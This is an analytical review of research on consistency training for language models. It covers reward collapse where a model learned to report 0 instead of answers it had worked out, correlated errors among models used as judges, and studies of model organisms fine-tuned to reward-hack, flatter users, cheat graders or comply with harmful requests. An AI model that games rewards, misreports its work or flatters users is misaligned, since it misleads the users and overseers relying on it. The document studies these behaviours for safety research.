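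On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply just as the reward jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, since 32 identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. It also solved a problem about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. All of its attempts ended in 0, so each received full reward. The model could still solve the problems, but training had taught it not to report the answers it worked out.

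The constant answer is rewarded only because the pseudo-labels change with the model. When Shafayat and colleagues took the labels from the original model and kept them fixed, training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with changing labels. With a stored label of 68.4 g, answering 0 gets no reward, but if the stored label is wrong, the model learns the mistake. Gkountouras and colleagues saw the same contrast. Their method collapsed within a few steps when the teacher changed along with the model. Even with a frozen teacher, a second round of training added at most a point, and a third made the results worse.

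Shafayat's experiments included two other remedies, stopping early and using easier problems. A labelled set of about 1% of the data was enough to find the best stopping point. Training on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse and needed no labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses agreement between a model's answers to a question and to its rephrasings, and reports stable results where ordinary majority voting declined. A model that answers 0 to everything would also satisfy this constraint, so the constraint makes the collapse harder to reach but does not rule it out.

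Training on agreement has therefore worked when the most common answer was usually right, the model's mistakes were unrelated to one another, and either the labels stayed fixed or training stopped in time. A developer can't confirm the first two conditions without some known correct answers to compare against.

### Errors that survive resampling

Tan and colleagues found that errors a model repeats in all 16 attempts do not become rarer with size, although other errors do. A resampling check therefore catches a smaller share of a larger model's errors. Suppose a small model is wrong on 30% of questions and a large model on 10%, and each repeats the same wrong answer every time on 5% of questions. The check then misses a sixth of the small model's errors and half of the large model's. If right answers always pass, passing the check raises confidence in an answer from 70% to 93% for the small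 model, but only from 90% to 95% for the large one. Agreement from the large model is slightly more trustworthy, but most of that confidence was justified before the check.

If a model makes the same error on every attempt, consistency training can't correct it by comparing attempts, because there is no disagreement to remove. Related questions or another model might expose the error.

### Errors that different models share

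A second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

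Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also look like an error shared by all the best models. But agreement on tempting wrong answers still makes a second opinion less useful. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Weaker models probably explain part of the vote's shortfall.

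The same problem affects models that judge which of two replies is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies. By the standard formula for $n$ measurements with equal pairwise correlation $\rho$, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, six such judges are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.42), or about 1.9, independent ones, close to the paper's figure of 1.88. Adding five weaker open models raised the paper's figure to 3.83, because models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within them.

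Other results look more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one error every time. This is compatible with the 60% above, which counts only questions that both models get wrong. If the second model is wrong on a fifth of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases, the overlap is 10%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16–21%. This doesn't show that their errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either model, two models that err independently, each 20% of the time, would overlap by 11%.

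### What this implies for a second model as examiner

The strength of cross-examination as evidence depends on how often the examiner accepts the examinee's false claims. Suppose two examiners question the earlier model that is right 70% of the time, and each accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. An answer that passes one examiner is right with probability 0.88. If the examiners' errors are independent, an answer that passes both is right with probability 0.96. But if 80% of the wrong answers that fool the first examiner also fool the second, the probability is only 0.90.

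A developer should therefore choose an examiner that is accurate and makes different errors from the examinee, and measure both qualities on questions with known answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on a second model helped most when that model was larger and came from a different family, though even a 3-billion-parameter model helped a little. A second review by the same model adds less than a review by a different model because it repeats more of the first review's findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models.

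The models should also reach their verdicts separately. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small models that exchanged opinions became confident in false claims together, and their agreement was then weak evidence of truth.

An examiner that knows less than the examinee can also penalize correct answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated less accurate models because it accepted the errors it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Using such grades as a reward would train a stronger model to repeat the examiner's mistakes.

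## Effects of consistency training on models that already misbehave

A model can misbehave consistently, just as it can consistently repeat a factual error. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), David Demitri Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested what consistency training does to models that misbehave. They hypothesize that the effect depends on how stable the misbehaviour is. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task under one wording and solves it honestly under another. Its responses conflict, so training it to be consistent may remove the cheating. If a model flatters the user under every wording, its responses already agree, and training on them may make it flatter users more often.

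### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani used model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to show one kind of misbehaviour so that researchers can study it. The table describes the four kinds and gives the average rate of misbehaviour before consistency training.

| Misbehaviour | What the model learned from | What the test measures | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | Cheating on 24 tasks, such as picking the most lenient grader | 76% |
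| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | Harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" goes with a good rating | Following this pattern where it no longer holds | 40% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which it confirms a user's correct answer | Confirming a wrong answer | 78% |

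They started from seven open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, each with and without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each kind of organism, they fine-tuned the models of up to 20 billion parameters with five random seeds each and the 70B models with one. This produced 27 organisms of each kind, or 108 in total.

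Each experiment had three phases:

1. Fine-tune a model to misbehave.
2. Give the resulting organism new prompts (500 in the published example) and use a consistency method to turn its responses into pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune the organism on the pseudo-labels, then compare its misbehaviour with the rate after phase 1.

Five of the seven methods produce pseudo-labels in this way:

- *Self-Confidence* samples three responses and keeps the one whose tokens the model found most probable on average.
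- *Diverse-Decoding* generates three responses by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- *Multi-View Consistency* asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the ordinary one only if GPT-4o-mini finds that it matches at least one of the others.
- *Self-Refinement* has the model draft a response and then write an improved version.
- *Self-Rewarding* has the model score its own response from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

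The other two are BCT, which trains the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would without the cue, and ACT, which does the same for the model's internal processing.

### How often misbehaviour fell

The table shows the number of runs in which the rate of misbehaviour fell. The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, for the five pseudo-label methods on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

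| Misbehaviour | Runs | Runs with a fall | Share, all methods | Share, pseudo-label methods | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 111 | 63% | 53% | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 115 | 72% | 64% | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 86 | 50% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 43 | 25% | 25% | +4.2 |

These totals come from the paper's tables and add up to 682 runs. The paper's text gives 602, apparently because it counts 80 runs for BCT and ACT together, while the tables list 80 for each. The paper also gives two sets of percentages for single methods, because some of the percentages exclude the 70B models.

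In runs that used neither BCT nor ACT, reward hacking fell barely more than half the time. Emergent misalignment fell more often, but usually by very little. A 25% share for sycophancy means that it fell in a quarter of the runs and either rose or stayed the same in the rest. It could not rise in a model organism that already confirmed every wrong answer.

Africa and Mani report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for the sycophancy result, which overstates the certainty. Their test compares the share with 50%, as if sycophancy had to rise or fall in every run, and it treats the 174 runs as independent although they started from only 27 organisms.

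Most of the average rise in sycophancy also comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning. Across the pseudo-label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in that model and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise over all five models was about 4 points, so the other three must have risen by only about half a point each on average.

Africa and Mani credit the near-zero effect on the instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. But instruction tuning has other stages, and comparing a model only before and after the whole process can't show which stage protects it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three open model families after each stage and found that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that training on preferences isn't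 the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that such training protects a model later.

### Results for BCT and ACT

BCT and ACT had much larger effects than the pseudo-label methods. Each cell covers 20 runs and gives the share in which misbehaviour fell, followed by the average change in percentage points.

| Misbehaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
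| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Some of these changes may reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop cheating because it no longer can. It may also confirm a user's wrong arithmetic because it can't work out the right answer.

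The MMLU figures contradict each other. In the appendix, the 482 pseudo-label runs on the smaller models average 52% when broken down by method, but the same number of runs average only 33% when broken down by model. Until somebody resolves this, the near-complete removal of reward hacking is weak evidence that BCT and ACT teach a model to behave well.

### Choosing the highest-scoring response

Africa and Mani also analyse in theory what happens when a method samples $k$ responses to one prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. Let $S(Y)$ be the score of response $Y$, let $M(Y)$ be 1 if the response is misaligned and 0 if it isn't, and let

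$$\eta(s)=P\big(M(Y)=1\mid S(Y)=s\big)$$

be the chance that a response with score $s$ is misaligned. They prove that if $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, selection makes a misaligned response at least as likely as a single random sample would, and that a larger $k$ can't lower this probability. If $\eta$ never increases, the reverse holds. The reason is that the highest of several scores tends to exceed a single one, so selection moves the choice towards whatever high-scoring responses have in common.

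Suppose a user claims that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7). The model agrees 60% of the time and corrects the user 40% of the time. If agreement always scores higher, the method trains on a correction only when all $k$ samples are corrections, so it trains on agreement with probability $1-0.4^k$. If corrections always score higher, it trains on agreement with probability $0.6^k$.

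| Responses sampled | Agreement scores higher | Correction scores higher | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% | 60% |

A developer could use the result as a warning before training, by scoring a batch of responses and checking whether the high-scoring ones are worse. The developer would need to recognise misbehaviour in the batch, but would not need to know the right response to every prompt.

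In the experiments, scores were poor predictors of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points from the lowest-scoring tenth of responses to the highest. For Diverse-Decoding on a reward-hacking 70B model, for example, it stayed between 47% and 56%. The proposition therefore predicts that selection will have little effect.

Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates for a reward-hacking version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how reward hacking changed for each number of candidates.

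| Method | 1 (no selection) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse-Decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-Rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

Making no selection worked as well, or nearly as well, as selecting among many candidates, but the exact pattern deserves little weight. The changes appear to be relative to a starting rate of 22.8%, because a related table lists a fall of 39.0% from that rate, which is too large to be in percentage points. They fit a test with 180 responses, 41 of which were hacks at the start. If that was the test, the difference between 17.1% and 19.5% is a single response.

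### Training on greedy answers without selection

Africa and Mani ran a control experiment to separate the effect of a consistency method from the effect of training a model on its own text. For each prompt, they generated the model's greedy answer, by always choosing the most probable next token, and fine-tuned the model on that answer without scoring, filtering or revising it. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

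| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

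The control reduced reward hacking more than three of the five methods did. Much of the reduction therefore doesn't depend on checking for consistency, though Diverse-Decoding is a clear exception. The control did not amplify sycophancy on average, but four of the five methods did.

Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the rise in sycophancy. But "selection" poorly describes the methods with the largest rises, since Self-Refinement rewrites one draft and Self-Rewarding grades one response. Diverse-Decoding, one of the two methods that choose among several candidates, slightly reduced sycophancy. Asking a model to improve or grade its own response may therefore contribute more to the rise than choosing between responses.

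The comparison is also imprecise. The control left out GPT-OSS-20B, and among matching runs, only Multi-View Consistency differed significantly from the control (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042 before correction for multiple comparisons). The control also always chose the most probable token, while most of the other methods sampled with some randomness.

In another test, an independent reward model chose among the organism's responses. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell in 13 runs and emergent misalignment in 15. The pattern therefore isn't limited to models that judge their own work, which matters because developers commonly use reward models to select training responses.

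### A shift in the training distribution

Since selection explained so little, Africa and Mani propose that the main cause is a difference between the pseudo-labels as a whole and the organism's usual responses. They define this shift as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of pseudo-labels for a prompt $x$ and $P_\theta$ is the organism's own distribution of responses. A method can shift the distribution without choosing between good and bad candidates, for example by making every response shorter or more formal.

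As further evidence, the researchers replaced half of the pseudo-labels for the reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B with responses from other models. With responses from the original 8B model, the fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. With responses from the instruction-tuned 70B model, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The researchers infer that the source of the labels matters more than their quality. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures are both for training with no labels replaced, so repeated measurements can evidently differ by at least five points.

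Work on emergent misalignment makes it plausible that style has an effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but a difference in response length largely explained the cure. After the researchers equalized the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Africa and Mani capped their pseudo-labels at 256 tokens, so length might have affected their results too.

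This account is incomplete, and Africa and Mani say that a full causal explanation remains open. A model that trains on unaltered samples of its own responses has, on average, nothing to learn, because each response already appears as often as the model would produce it. With a single candidate, most of the shift must therefore come from sampling settings that favour likely tokens, which make typical responses more typical. This effect alone should have strengthened both sycophancy and reward hacking, since both started at over 75%, but reward hacking fell. The paper doesn't report the shift for each method, so readers can't check whether larger shifts go with larger changes in behaviour.

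### Stability and model size

Africa and Mani tested whether sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking by comparing the pseudo-labels that the instruction-tuned 8B and 70B Llama models gave for the same prompts. The two models' labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to inflate a count to guessing the test cases.

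This fits the hypothesis, but it compares two models instead of comparing one model's responses to different wordings of the same prompt. Coding tasks also allow more varied responses than arithmetic problems, even from an honest model. A more direct test would rephrase the prompts before training, measure how often each organism's misbehaviour persists, and check whether that rate predicts how training affects the misbehaviour.

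Such a test would be especially useful for the largest models, where reward hacking changed direction. The table covers only the pseudo-label methods.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs with a fall, up to 20B | Runs with a fall, 70B | Average change, 70B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0 of 10 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 10 of 10 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 46% | 9 of 10 | −25.5 |
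| Sycophancy | 24% | 4 of 10 | +8.2 |

Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the cheating stable. Without a measurement of stability, however, this hypothesis could explain either a rise or a fall after the fact. The ten runs in each row also started from only two organisms, one for each 70B model, so the reversal may not hold for other organisms.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the role of uniform responses. The researchers rewarded five small instruction-tuned models for matching their own majority answer on a mixture of mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts. They used three sets of jailbreaks, giving 15 combinations of model and set. In the 12 combinations where the model complied with fewer than half the jailbreaks before training, compliance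 fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. In the other three, it went from 82% to 94%, from 90% to 88% and from 74% to 0%.

Training therefore didn't always reinforce the majority behaviour. Khattar and colleagues point out that the method compares only the endings of responses. Refusals tend to end alike, so they match one another and are rewarded, while harmful responses end in many different ways. The models were also less accurate on the mathematics problems than models given the same training without jailbreaks.

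### Why earlier studies reduced sycophancy

BCT and ACT made ordinary models less sycophantic in the experiments of Chua, Irpan and their colleagues. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved on clean prompts. The ordinary models were mostly not sycophantic there, so training copied good behaviour to the biased prompts. The organisms had learned to be sycophantic in general, so their responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and training copied that behaviour.

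The explanation is plausible, but the published example doesn't fit it well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the biased prompt adds the user's claim that the answer is 14. Since the clean prompt contains no user opinion for the model to agree with, a wrong answer to it would have to be an arithmetic mistake, which is quite possible given the low MMLU scores.

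The paper may also have used a different version of BCT. Its main text describes BCT as Chua and colleagues used it, with a response to the clean prompt as the target, but its appendix describes matching the model's token predictions over the ending that the two prompts share. In the published example, the prompts share almost no ending, so this version would have very little to match. It is therefore unclear how far the sycophancy result applies to BCT in its usual form.

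Models that misbehave only when a trigger is present provide better evidence that BCT works because of good behaviour on clean prompts. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, a project that Africa supervised, Gautam and Shah fine-tuned three models on harmful advice, using a prompt that described each model as having this harmful trait. Afterwards, the models almost never misbehaved without the prompt but gave misaligned responses 29–40% of the time with it (for advice on extreme sports).

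Gautam and Shah then recorded about 200 responses without the prompt and trained each model to give the same responses when the prompt was present. Misaligned responses fell by 96–100%. Training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced misaligned responses only partly. The improvement carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, though a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant still produced misaligned responses about 11–17% of the time. A commenter worried that the models might have learned to ignore system instructions in general, and one of the researchers agreed that the models might now ignore instructions to give harmful advice.

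However, a model that starts with good responses can still end up misbehaving. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused or safely answered every harmful training request. They trained each model to respond without a cue as it would with a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", then used the updated model as the teacher for the next round. Over many rounds, the models became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, including ones not used in training. Training with a cue that told the model not to help did not have this effect.

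Unlike BCT, this trains the model towards its behaviour with the cue rather than without it, and the teacher keeps changing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also report each model's results from the point in training where it scored worst on safety. Even so, checking that the first set of responses was safe would not have revealed the problem.

### Side effects and untested misbehaviour

Consistency training also changed behaviour that it didn't target. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. Higher scores mean more harmful compliance, as the main text says, although one passage in the appendix describes the increase as a recovery of safety. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing again for harmful behaviour afterwards.

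Language models judged many of the responses, and their mistakes may have affected the results. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave each response an alignment score from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. Africa and Mani tried cut-offs from 20 to 40, and with each one, misalignment fell in at least 96% of 75 runs. That suggests the cut-off matters little, but they don't explain why this share is so much higher than the 72% in their main results.

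All the misbehaviour was also artificial. A model that learned from about 20 arithmetic problems to confirm answers may respond differently to consistency training than one that learned flattery from human writing and ratings. Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive their overseers. They expect deception to be coherent and directed at a goal, in which case their hypothesis predicts that consistency training would strengthen it.
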